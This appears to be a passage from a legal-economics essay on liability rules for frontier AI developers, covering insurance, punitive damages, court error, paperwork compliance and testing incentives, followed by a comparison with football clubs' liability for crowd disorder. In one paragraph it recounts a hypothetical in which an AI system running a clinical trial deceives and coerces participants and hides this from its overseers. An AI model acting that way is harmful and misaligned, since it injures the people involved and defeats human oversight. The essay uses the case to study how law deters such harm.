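Lower damages for all developers, careful or not, could improve safety in one case, where precautions reduce the size of an accident instead of its probability. *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) describes a proposal by Boyd and Ingberman (1994) to set damages below the full harm in this case. Ramakrishnan's example of a developer choosing between a $1 trillion and a $5 trillion disaster shows why this might work. If damages were only 5 per cent of the harm, the developer would owe $50 billion or $250 billion. It could pay either from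 its $500 billion in assets, so the safer release would save it $2 billion in expected damages. Under full liability the safer release would save it nothing, because either disaster would take all its assets. But with lower damages the developer would also have less reason to prevent the disaster altogether.

### Asking for less care and getting more

The developer will adopt the advanced programme if the court requires it, but only the basic one if the court requires the comprehensive programme. Ganuza and Gomez prove more generally that when a party cannot pay for the harm it might cause, the best negligence standard is the lower of x* and the most care the party would take to protect its assets. The developer with $5 billion would adopt a programme costing up to $60 million to protect its assets.

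In one worked example, the efficient standard of care is achievable as long as the party has assets worth at least 37 per cent of the harm it might cause. Suppose the harm is $10 million and the party has $3 million. Efficient care would reduce the risk of an accident to 10 per cent, but if the court requires it, the party does not comply and the risk is 33 per cent. If the court requires slightly less care, the party complies and the risk falls to 12 per cent.

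The best standard therefore depends on how wealthy the regulated parties are. Ganuza and Gomez find that, under fairly common conditions, the standard should be higher when the regulated population is richer. For AI, this is a reason not to use the same threshold for a start-up and for a company with $100 billion. But a lower standard for poorer developers would give a rich company a reason to move its riskiest models into a subsidiary with few assets, so a legislature would have to count the parent company's assets too.

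Another option is proportional liability, under which a negligent party pays only for the share of the risk that its negligence added. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) argue for it in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, which Ramakrishnan cites on the weakness of strict liability when parties face insolvency. Proportional liability would make no difference to the developer in Ramakrishnan's example. If the court required the advanced programme, which would have halved the risk, and the developer had only the basic one, it would owe half of the $200 billion in damages, which is still twenty times what it owns.

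### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A more direct remedy is to ensure that developers have more money at stake. They are unlikely to do this voluntarily. If a developer with $5 billion bought $200 billion of insurance, 97.5 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's 1986 model, a party in this position buys no insurance unless it is risk-averse and has enough assets. Under negligence, no party in the model buys any, because taking due care and owing nothing is cheaper.

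A legislature could require insurance instead. In Shavell's 2005 model, a party may carry out a risky activity only if its assets and insurance together reach a set amount. If the insurer can observe the party's precautions and base the premium on them, the party behaves as though it owned the full required amount. The table applies this model to the developer with $5 billion, under strict liability for a $200 billion accident.

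| Required assets plus insurance | Developer's choice | Developer's expected cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic | $60 million |
| $20 billion | Advanced | $150 million |
| $40 billion | Comprehensive | $240 million |
| $200 billion | Comprehensive | $400 million |

A $40 billion requirement is enough to make the developer take the right level of care, even though it covers only a fifth of the harm. To get the right number of releases as well, the law would have to require the full $200 billion, so that the developer paid society's whole cost of $400 million.

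Adequate insurance also undermines the case for rewarding diligence with lower damages. If the law required $200 billion of cover but exempted developers from liability once they had at least the advanced programme, the developer would choose that programme, at $50 million, instead of the comprehensive one it would have chosen under strict liability. Without insurance, the exemption improved matters only because the developer couldn't pay the full damages.

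These results depend on the insurer being able to tell the programmes apart. If it cannot, and has to cover the entire $200 billion, the developer has nothing to gain from safety and takes no precautions. The insurer would expect this and charge $4 billion, most of what the developer owns. If the developer had to insure only $20 billion, it would still risk losing its own assets, so it would keep the basic programme. But each release would cost it about $210 million instead of $60 million, which would at least discourage it from releasing models of little value.

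Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a rule that bars any party whose assets fall below a minimum from an activity. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement. When they can't, either may be better, because insurance, unlike an asset requirement, makes people less careful.

The drawback of an asset requirement is that it excludes parties that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A $40 billion minimum would bar the developer with $5 billion even if that developer were willing to adopt the comprehensive programme and its model were worth $1 billion to society. An insurance requirement can also exclude people who cannot afford the premium. Shavell thinks this is less of a problem for firms, which may be able to borrow against their future profits.

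A legislature could also make parent companies or other related parties liable. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if those parties have assets of their own and can control what the injurer does.

### The nuclear precedent

Insurers might refuse to cover unlimited losses from an accident that has never happened, or might charge more than anyone could pay. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap, which in effect left the public to bear any larger loss.

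*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar system for frontier AI, in which only the developer would be liable, up to a cap well above what it could pay from its own assets. A high cap combined with compulsory insurance increases the amount at stake. If the developer in the example were fully insured up to a $40 billion cap, it would behave as if it had $40 billion to lose instead of $5 billion.

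The proposal also relies on insurers to act as private regulators. It predicts that they would have to pool their money to cover risks of this size, as nuclear insurers do, and so would have less reason to compete by overlooking bad practice and more reason to pay for safety research that would benefit them all. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for nuclear accidents, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with its policyholders. The utilities also have their own insurer for some other kinds of cover, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out inspections and shares good practice. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

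Insurance does not always reduce harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the carelessness that comes with being insured causes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that this is most likely when something was already distorting the insured company's decisions, such as a shortage of assets, overconfident founders or a race for customers.

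Whether insurers then succeed depends on the type of risk and policyholder, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Trout sees much more potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders than in small risks and accidents involving a company's own products, where market forces already encourage care. He doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear without government intervention. He suggests requiring insurance only for catastrophic AI risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and encouraging a specialist insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders. The requirement would rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. This fits the example, because a captive funded only by the developer would add little to the $5 billion already at stake.

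In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He concludes that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, directly or through insurance. A cap relieves them of some of that risk, but the developer in the example would still face a larger loss under a high cap with compulsory insurance than under unlimited liability without insurance. Weil favours insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so he objects mainly to the cap.

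### Penalties before a catastrophe

The law can also penalise carelessness before it causes a disaster, while the developer still has money to lose. Suppose a regulator fined any developer that released a model without the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion saves $145 million by choosing the basic programme, so a fine of more than $145 million would make it choose the comprehensive one if it were sure to be caught. If the regulator inspected only one release in ten, the fine would have to be about $1.5 billion, which the developer could still pay. After a $200 billion accident, even a surcharge ten times that size would have no effect, because the damages would already exceed everything the developer has.

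The regulator would have to know which programme to require, which Shavell sees as the main limit on safety regulation. He notes that regulation also doesn't make companies pay for the harm that remains after they comply, so they still engage in too much risky activity. He also considers the threat of prison, which can influence people who have no more money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive for society.

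Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing an average of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

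This penalty falls on a developer that may still be able to pay, unlike a surcharge after the catastrophe itself. It also rewards precautions. If better safeguards had reduced the risk of catastrophe to 0.02 per cent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million.

However, $2 billion is too low if some deployments carry the same risk without causing a smaller accident first. Courts would then have to multiply the award, as they would for harm that victims cannot always trace.

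How well the proposal works therefore depends on how common such warnings are. In Ramakrishnan's example, if there were 1,000 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, courts could charge for the whole risk with awards of $200 million each. With only 10, the awards would have to be $20 billion each, four times what the developer owns. Awards of $5 billion would still lead it to choose the comprehensive programme, as long as its precautions prevented near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion. Weil acknowledges that measures aimed at smaller accidents could do much less to prevent the largest ones.

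American law is also an obstacle, because victims could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that courts normally require for punitive damages, and courts are reluctant to let those damages far exceed compensation. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, but he thinks they could do this better than a regulator could before release, because they would have seen how the system failed. He accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

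## Economic theory: judging diligence and the incentive to look for risks

The comparisons so far assumed that whoever applied a discount could see which safety programme the developer had. In practice, judges have to work this out from test reports, emails and conflicting expert testimony, and they sometimes get it wrong. Their mistakes change how much care developers take, even if mistakes for and against developers are equally common. Because a finding of diligence rests on evidence, a developer also has to consider what evidence it creates, and it is sometimes better off not knowing how dangerous its model is.

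### Courts that misjudge care

Let q(x) be the probability that a court finds a developer diligent when it has spent x on real precautions. If that finding earns a discount of d, the developer's expected costs are

x + p(x)H − p(x)q(x)dH

This is the earlier formula with q(x)d in place of d(x). A precaution that halves the risk of an accident now adds to the incentive for care only if it more than doubles the developer's chance of convincing the court.

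Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what this means for negligence. They write in terms of harmful activity, but their result carries over to care. At the efficient level x*, a party has a reason to take too much care if

q′(x*)p(x*)H > q(x*)

and too little if the inequality runs the other way. Here q′(x*) is the amount by which one more dollar of care raises the chance of a favourable finding. Multiplying it by the remaining expected harm gives the party's gain. The right-hand side is its loss compared with strict liability. At x*, the extra dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm, but with probability q(x*) the party would have escaped paying for that harm anyway.

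Suppose $100 million of expected harm remains at x* and the developer has an even chance of a favourable finding. Another $1 million of care is worth $500,000 less to the developer than to society. If that spending also raises the chance of a favourable finding by one percentage point, the developer gains about $1 million, which more than offsets the $500,000 shortfall, and it will spend too much. It will spend too little if the chance rises by only a tenth of a point, because the gain is then $100,000. A smaller liability discount for a favourable finding reduces the distortion but doesn't change its direction.

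The next table again uses the $20 billion accident and a developer that can pay for it. The law exempts developers whose care at least matches the advanced programme, but courts apply this standard imperfectly. The extended programme costs $100 million and reduces the risk to 0.4 per cent. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Cost to society | Chance of exemption, demanding court | Developer's cost | Chance of exemption, undiscerning court | Developer's cost |
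|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0% | 400 | 30% | 280 |
| Basic programme | 210 | 5% | 200 | 70% | 70 |
| Advanced programme | 150 | 40% | 110 | 75% | 75 |
| Extended programme | 180 | 95% | 104 | 80% | 116 |
| Cheapest option | Advanced | | Extended | | Basic |

The demanding court often finds the advanced programme inadequate, so the developer pays for extra precautions mainly to avoid being held liable. The undiscerning court barely distinguishes the basic programme from the advanced one, so the developer chooses the cheaper basic programme. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the advanced programme whichever court heard the case.

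Calfee and Craswell warn in their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, that courts can be right on average without producing the right level of care. In one of their examples, courts are as likely to set the standard too high as too low, but parties still take too much care unless the best level of care would remove nearly all the risk. A party that fears large losses takes even more care.

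Changing the damages can help, but the usual method of dividing damages by the probability of having to pay does not work under ordinary negligence. Calfee and Craswell find that it sets damages too high, and that where parties already take too much care, damages should be less than the harm. If a negligent party pays only for the risk it added beyond what the standard allows, as under proportional liability, uncertainty can cause too little care but not too much, and the usual method works. Courts could also raise or lower the official standard to offset the distortion, but Calfee and Craswell caution that little is known about how changing a jury instruction affects verdicts.

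Their most elegant solution would charge parties for expected harm above the level the standard allows and pay those who stay below it. This amounts to strict liability with a fixed rebate, so a mistake about the standard changes the rebate but not the reward for spending another dollar on care. But everyone who carries out the activity would have to come to court, including those who never had an accident.

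The law article *Probabilistic Compliance* takes a clearer position on vague rules. It argues that people tend to comply more when rules are less uncertain, but that the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. The second effect is a particular concern for a diligence discount, because advisers can learn what persuades a judge as well as what prevents accidents.

### Paperwork instead of precautions

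Some spending raises q without lowering p. A developer might hire consultants to write policies nobody reads, or set up a safety committee that never delays a release. If such cosmetic compliance costs c and raises the chance of a favourable finding by Δq, it pays whenever

p(x)Δq dH > c

Because the gain from paperwork is proportional to p(x), the same paperwork is worth most to the developer with the riskiest model. Paperwork also weakens the incentive to take real precautions, since it reduces the damages that a developer would avoid paying by taking them.

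Suppose a developer with only the basic programme can spend $5 million on paperwork for a 50 per cent chance of passing it off as the advanced one. The developer that can pay for a $20 billion accident would get an 80 per cent discount. The one that has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm would get a full exemption. The table compares the two, with costs again in millions of dollars.

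| Safety measures | Risk of accident | Developer that can pay | Developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic programme | 1% | 210 | 60 |
| Basic programme and paperwork | 1% | 135 | 40 |
| Advanced programme | 0.5% | 70 | 50 |

The developer that can pay damages still buys the advanced programme. Paperwork would be cheaper for it only if the paperwork deceived the court more than 90% of the time. For the developer with $5 billion, the break-even point is 30%, because that developer is judgment-proof and real precautions save it very little in damages. This weakens the insolvency argument for negligence, which works only if courts are good at telling real precautions from fake ones.

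Under strict liability, developers can't use paperwork to reduce the compensation they owe. This is an advantage for the many precautions that a court would struggle to assess. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give the example of bonuses tied to short-term profit, which can encourage employees to break the law but which a court would find hard to tell from ordinary rewards for good work. They also expect courts to make more mistakes about what people do from day to day than about equipment, such as a lock on a cabinet. A legislature could therefore tie a liability discount for AI developers to things a judge can check, such as access controls and usage logs, but developers would then neglect whatever isn't on the list.

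*Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The article calls for AI developers to document how they engage with risks and why they accept particular trade-offs, and it suggests that a federal body could certify these practices in exchange for capped liability. It stresses that the documents should reflect a real safety culture, but it also recommends detailed templates, which a developer can fill in without changing its practices.

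### When looking for trouble increases the bill

The case for a discount is much stronger when the precaution is looking for wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman study how the law should make companies pay for crimes and deliberate torts by their employees. American law traditionally holds the company strictly liable, even if the employee ignored explicit instructions. Screening new staff or tightening control over cash makes misconduct harder without affecting the chance that the authorities will sanction the company. Monitoring, investigating and reporting deter employees by raising the chance that misconduct comes to light, but the company is sanctioned when it does. Arlen and Kraakman say that strict liability therefore has "perverse effects", a phrase from the title of Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994).

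Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that employees of an AI company will conceal a dangerous test result, causing $50 million of harm. The authorities uncover one case in five, so they set the fine at $250 million to make the average penalty per case equal the harm. A monitoring programme would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of concealment to 6 per cent. The records it creates would also raise the authorities' chance of uncovering a case to one in two.

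| | Expected harm | Cost to society | Company's cost, fixed $250 million fine | Company's cost, $100 million fine if it monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |

With the fixed fine, the company would be worse off if it monitored, because it would be fined more often even though misconduct would become rarer. Cutting the fine to $100 million for a company that monitored would make monitoring worthwhile.

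This 60 per cent reduction only offsets the higher chance of detection, so unlike the earlier discounts for careful developers, it doesn't leave victims or the public to bear part of the cost. The company still expects to pay for all the harm, so it also has the right incentive when it decides how much business to do. Arlen and Kraakman recommend this kind of arrangement, which they call a composite regime and which combines high penalties with reductions for companies that carry out their enforcement duties. Even a fully compliant company owes the harm divided by the probability of detection.

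Their comparison of the two pure rules explains why they want a mixture.

| Aim | Better rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The right scale of activity | Strict liability | The company bears the full cost of misconduct |
| Punishing culpable employees inside the company | Strict liability | The government need not establish each employee's guilt |
| Prevention | Usually strict liability | The company knows better than a court which measures work |
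| Monitoring, investigating and reporting | Liability only for neglected duties | The company doesn't pay more because it looked |
| Convincing employees that the company will act | Liability only for neglected duties | The company still has a reason to investigate once the wrong has happened |

The 1991 American sentencing guidelines for companies are a composite regime, but Arlen and Kraakman think the guidelines give companies too little incentive to monitor and report. By the end of 1996, at least 18 states had adopted laws that keep companies' environmental audits out of evidence, and Arlen and Kraakman criticize these laws for the same reason. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, adds that the government generally needs to hold individual wrongdoers liable as well as the company.

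#### The decision to report

A company that has found a problem must decide whether to tell the authorities. Let π be the chance that they would find out anyway, S the full fine and s the reduced fine for a company that reports. Let K be the other costs of publicity, such as victims' claims and lost customers, which arise however the matter becomes public. Reporting is cheaper if

s + K < π(S + K)

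Suppose the AI company's monitoring uncovers a concealed test result. The full fine is $100 million, the authorities have a 50% chance of finding out, and publicity would cost the company another $20 million whether it reports the result or is caught. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company will report if the reduced fine is below $40 million. A $30 million fine would be low enough, and with the cost of publicity the company would still pay $50 million, which is the full harm.

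If publicity cost $100 million or more, even complete immunity from the fine would not be enough to persuade a company to report. A regulator's leniency may therefore achieve little while large private lawsuits remain possible. The government could pay companies to report, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that a company might then encourage misconduct to collect the reward.

Leniency for reporting also gives a company no incentive to look for risks, because a company that hasn't looked has nothing to report. This is a reason to make monitoring a separate duty.

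### Testing an AI model and keeping the results

Safety testing can prevent accidents by revealing flaws that the developer then fixes. It can also produce evidence that makes the developer liable for flaws it left unfixed.

Ramakrishnan argues that tort suits discourage AI developers from testing their models and disclosing what they find. A developer can use its test records to show that it took reasonable care, but the same records can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Drug and car makers have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test and recall their products. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although he notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose some of their safety protocols.

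Under strict liability, a developer owes compensation however careful it was, so an internal memo warning of a danger can't make it lose a case it would otherwise have won. Knowing about the danger also helps the developer prevent accidents that it would otherwise pay for. Under negligence, a developer may prefer not to know about a danger if courts are unlikely to blame it for failing to run the test that would have revealed it.

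Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem, because evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but compensation alone often gives too little incentive for care. He also thinks strict liability could make matters worse. A victim who no longer has to prove carelessness has to prove little more than causation, so evidence that a model can cause harm costs the developer more.

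His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what users do. Suppose this restricted access carries a 0.5 per cent risk of a $20 billion cyberattack, and victims could prove the model's role in 80 per cent of cases. Publishing the weights doubles the risk but cuts the share of cases in which victims could prove this to 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $80 million if it restricts access and $40 million if it publishes, so the more dangerous release is cheaper. Under negligence, if courts regard only restricted access as reasonable, the developer would owe nothing if it restricts access and would still expect to pay $40 million if it publishes.

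The argument depends heavily on how courts would judge the two releases. If they found both reasonable, the developer would owe nothing either way, and negligence would give it no reason to restrict access. Ramakrishnan's point about punitive damages also counts against him here, because a strictly liable developer could face them for a reckless release. The underlying problem is the burden of proving causation. If the law presumed causation when a developer had made its model's use untraceable, publishing would cost the strictly liable developer $200 million in expected damages. But this presumption would be hard to apply when an attacker could have used any of several published models, and it would discourage releases whose benefits outweigh their risks.

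The same difficulty arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A victim has to show that a substance can cause their disease, which is very hard if nobody has studied the substance, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do so. Ramakrishnan cites Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) on the perverse incentives this rule creates. Switching from negligence to strict liability doesn't remove them, because victims have to prove causation under both.

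Courts sometimes relax that requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan describes a 1998 ruling, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which the judge reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Under strict liability, victims might have less evidence of carelessness to offer, and Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might then scrutinise causation more closely.

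#### What negligence suits bring to light

A victim who has to prove fault must investigate how the defendant behaved. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that this is a major advantage of negligence. Customers and other outsiders learn from litigation which companies are risky, and demand for those companies' services falls. Negligence can therefore reduce the scale of a dangerous activity. This effect is weaker for harm to strangers, because customers may not care much about a risk that falls on someone else.

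Fluet and Mungan study the same effect in a formal model in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*. They find that damage to defendants' reputations makes strict liability less desirable in the typical case, where courts don't impose liability as a matter of course. The pattern can differ in contract law, where strict liability often reveals which parties tend to promise too much, according to Shapira, Jacob and Kaplan (2024) in *An Information-Production Theory of Contract Law*. That may be relevant to developers that publish safety commitments.

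Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but doubts that it justifies making every victim prove fault. If a model malfunctions flagrantly, he thinks it may be wrong to impose extra costs on a victim with a strong case just so the public can learn more. He also expects victims to look for evidence of fault even if they don't have to prove it, because it increases their damages. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has alleged that OpenAI rushed out a chatbot over the objections of some of its safety researchers. But the estate sued under existing law, where evidence of fault may decide whether it wins at all, so the case is weak evidence of what victims would do if they didn't have to prove fault.

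These benefits are also in tension with the incentive to test. Lawsuits can reveal only what a company recorded, and a company that might have to hand over damaging documents has a reason not to write them. Keeping safety tests out of evidence, as the environmental audit laws do, protects developers that test but deprives victims and the public of the results. The composite regime avoids this trade-off by admitting the tests as evidence and reducing the penalty instead.

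### Who should decide whether a developer was diligent

Every version of the discount needs a judge, and the main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Judge | Expertise | Timing | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Generalist judges and jurors, who rely on each side's experts | After the harm | Low, though settlements keep many cases from reaching a verdict |
| Regulator | Specialist staff who can compare developers | Before release and during use | Lobbying, and officials who hope to work in the industry |
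| Licensed private auditor | Specialists on market salaries | Before release and during use | High if the developer chooses and pays the auditor |

Knowing how the model failed helps a court judge the developer's diligence, but it can also make a missing precaution look more obvious than it was at the time. Developers choose their precautions years before they learn whether a court considers them adequate, so an uncertain standard can distort the care they take. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) argues that such uncertainty is costly for companies when larger departures from the law attract more enforcement.

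A certificate issued before release removes most of the uncertainty. But developers then know exactly what they have to satisfy, which makes cosmetic compliance easier, and the certificate can't account for failures that nobody foresaw. Ramakrishnan nevertheless wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs, because liability alone gives developers too little reason to investigate. *Catastrophic Liability* points to aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires records throughout development that regulators can audit, and claims that these requirements have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Aviation regulators, however, could draw on a long history of accidents when they wrote their rules, while an AI regulator would have to certify safety methods that have a much shorter record.

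Private auditors could probably keep up with new methods more easily, and some AI bills would license them for this purpose. However, a developer could profit from hiring a lenient one. In the $20 billion example, a developer with only the basic programme would save $160 million in expected damages if an auditor wrongly certified it for the 80 per cent discount. That is far more than an honest audit is likely to cost, so the developer could afford to shop around. A legislature could make this harder by having a regulator assign the auditors, repeat some of their inspections and withdraw the licences of those that missed obvious failures.

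The certificate could also create a presumption of diligence that a court may overturn. If an accident later showed that the developer withheld test results from its auditor, the court could cancel the discount, while a developer that disclosed the same results would keep it. Disclosure to the auditor would then protect the developer instead of only creating evidence against it. But losing a percentage discount may cost nothing to a developer that can't pay the full damages, so the auditor would need the power to fine it before any accident for withholding results.

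## Football: clubs' liability for crowd disorder

Football's governing bodies routinely decide how much a club's precautions should count after something has gone wrong. When spectators run onto the pitch, throw lighters or chant abuse, their club pays, although it doesn't employ them and can only partly control them. The European governing body UEFA, the world body FIFA and England's Football Association (the FA) all consider a club's precautions, but they disagree about whether a careful club should pay less or nothing at all.

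### UEFA's two standards

UEFA (2026) applies two standards in its current Disciplinary Regulations, in force since 10 June 2026. The first, in Article 16(1), covers the organisation of matches and makes clubs liable for incidents of any kind unless they can prove that they were not negligent "in any way". This is a negligence standard with the burden of proof reversed, and it is demanding because a single unattended gate might be enough to defeat a club's defence.

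Clubs are strictly liable for the behaviour of their own supporters. Under Article 16(2), they are liable for pitch invasions, thrown objects, flares, laser pointers, provocative messages, damage to the stadium, disturbances during national anthems and any other crowd disturbance, "even if they can prove the absence of any negligence". The negligence rule therefore covers little except organisational failures, such as blocked stairways, and trouble caused by people who support the other side or neither side. Article 8 makes strict liability the default whenever a club's players, officials or supporters break a UEFA rule.

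The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against UEFA's decisions, explained in *PSV Eindhoven v UEFA* (case 2002/A/423) why clubs are liable for their supporters' conduct even when the clubs are not at fault. Supporters of the Dutch club had directed racist chants at Arsenal players during a Champions League match in 2002. The court reasoned that UEFA has no disciplinary power over spectators, so if a club could escape liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures, nobody would answer to UEFA for the abuse.

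*Feyenoord Rotterdam v UEFA* (2007/A/1217) took this much further. UEFA had expelled the club from the 2006–07 UEFA Cup after rioting at an away match in Nancy, France. Feyenoord argued that the rioters had not bought their tickets from the club and that it couldn't control them. The court upheld the expulsion, treating anyone a reasonable observer would take for a Feyenoord supporter as one, regardless of who had sold the ticket.

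A visiting club can vet its ticket buyers and send stewards, but it can't search people at the host's gates. The argument in the PSV case is about finding somebody to punish, and it would justify strict liability even if clubs could do nothing about disorder. The argument is also weaker where the state can prosecute the offenders.

### What a precaution is worth to a club

UEFA publishes a list of standard sanctions, which its panels may depart from. The standard fine is €500 per flare for a first offence and 50 per cent more for a second. A club whose supporters light 40 flares can therefore expect a fine of €20,000, or €30,000 if it has offended recently. Because liability is strict, the panel does not have to judge how good the club's searches were, but the club still saves €500 or €750 for each flare its stewards find at the gate.

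Article 23(3) also allows for reduced penalties. If a club's supporters behave in a racist way, the panel may treat "effective preventive measures" as a mitigating circumstance. For the offences listed in Article 16(2), it may do the same for an immediate reaction by the club's security. In both cases, the panel decides whether to reduce the penalty and by how much.

A panel considers the discount for racist conduct only after supporters have chanted, so the club's measures have failed at least once. The discount can therefore apply only if "effective" measures are those likely to work in general, which is harder for a panel to judge than whether the chanting took place. The regulations also do not specify whether the discount can reduce a club's sanction below the minimum for racist conduct, which is a fine plus either a partial stadium closure or a restriction on selling tickets for away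 matches.

The discount for a quick reaction now covers everything in Article 16(2), including missiles and flares. The previous edition (UEFA, 2024) offered it only for pitch invasions and provocative messages. Suppose a panel halved the standard €15,000 fine for a pitch invasion because stewards caught the invader within seconds. A club with fast stewards would then save €7,500 by stopping him at the barrier, instead of €15,000. This weakens the incentive to prevent invasions, as discounts for careful parties often do. But this discount is easier to justify than most, because a fast reaction usually reduces the harm as well, so a fine based on the harm would also fall.

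UEFA also rewards prevention through its definition of a pitch invasion. Only an "effective" invasion counts, a condition that UEFA's panels already applied in practice and that UEFA wrote into Article 16(2) in 2026. In a letter to national associations, reproduced in the Spanish football federation's (RFEF) *Circular Nº 79* (2026), UEFA explains that an invasion is effective if the invader reaches the field of play, and that the aim is to encourage clubs to make security efforts. The panel therefore only has to decide whether the person reached the field, and a club that stops him at the advertising boards is not liable for an invasion. The panel can still treat the attempt as another kind of crowd disturbance, for which there is no standard fine.

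Article 23(2) lets the panel reduce or drop a sanction if information the club gives UEFA proves decisive in uncovering or establishing a breach. This is the kind of leniency for reporting that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies. It probably matters more for match-fixing than for crowd trouble, which usually happens in front of tens of thousands of people.

UEFA's panels can order a club to pay compensation for damage as well as a fine. The discounts in Article 23(3) apply to "disciplinary measures", which include fines, closures and points deductions but not compensation. So, as the regulations are worded, a club whose stewards respond quickly may get a smaller fine after its supporters rip out seats, but it still owes the other club for the seats. This would suit many advocates of strict liability for AI, since the injured party doesn't pay for the reward.

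### FIFA and the promise of future precautions

The September 2025 edition of FIFA's Disciplinary Code (FIFA, 2025) uses almost the same pair of standards. Article 17(1) lets a host avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent in any way. It also requires the host to assess the risk of the match, warn FIFA if it is especially high, follow the safety rules, protect the officials and the visiting team, work with the local authorities and keep order. Article 17(2) makes clubs and national associations strictly liable for their own supporters.

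FIFA's rule differs from UEFA's in covering the "invasion or attempted invasion" of the pitch. A club whose stewards catch an invader at the barrier has therefore still committed an offence under FIFA's code and can only hope for a lenient sanction, whereas under UEFA's it has a good chance of paying nothing. FIFA's rule makes more sense if the aim is to make clubs influence their supporters, and UEFA's if the aim is to make them guard the pitch.

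FIFA's minimum sanctions for a first offence of racist conduct by supporters are a match with a limited number of spectators and a fine of 20,000 Swiss francs. In exceptional cases, a panel can reduce the fine to 1,000 francs if the full amount would be an unreasonable financial burden. Under Article 15(7), the panel may also go below the minimum sanctions if the club commits to developing a comprehensive anti-discrimination plan with FIFA. FIFA must approve the plan, which has to cover education, stadium security and dialogue with supporters, and partnerships with outside groups.

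Such a deal rewards a club for precautions it has not yet taken. A club that did nothing before the incident can qualify, while one that had run an excellent programme for years has to promise something more. If clubs expect this deal after a first offence, they have less reason to spend money on precautions beforehand. But a panel can tailor the promise to what went wrong, which nobody could have done in advance, and the club can't rely on old paperwork.

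Article 15(7) requires a regular review of the education campaign a club has promised, but sets no penalty of its own for breaking that promise. FIFA can fine clubs that disobey a final decision, so a club could be fined for ignoring a plan written into the decision. Article 27 is tougher. It lets a panel suspend a sanction for a probationary period of one to four years and enforce it if the club commits a similar offence. UEFA has a similar power, normally for one to five years. If a stadium closure is suspended, the club benefits from future precautions only if they work, since another serious outbreak of chanting brings back the old sanction along with a new one.

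### The English due diligence defence

Under English football's rules, unlike UEFA's or FIFA's, a careful club can escape liability altogether for its own supporters' misconduct. The club must prove, on the balance of probabilities, both that the incident resulted from circumstances beyond its control and that the people responsible for preventing it had used "all due diligence" to do so.

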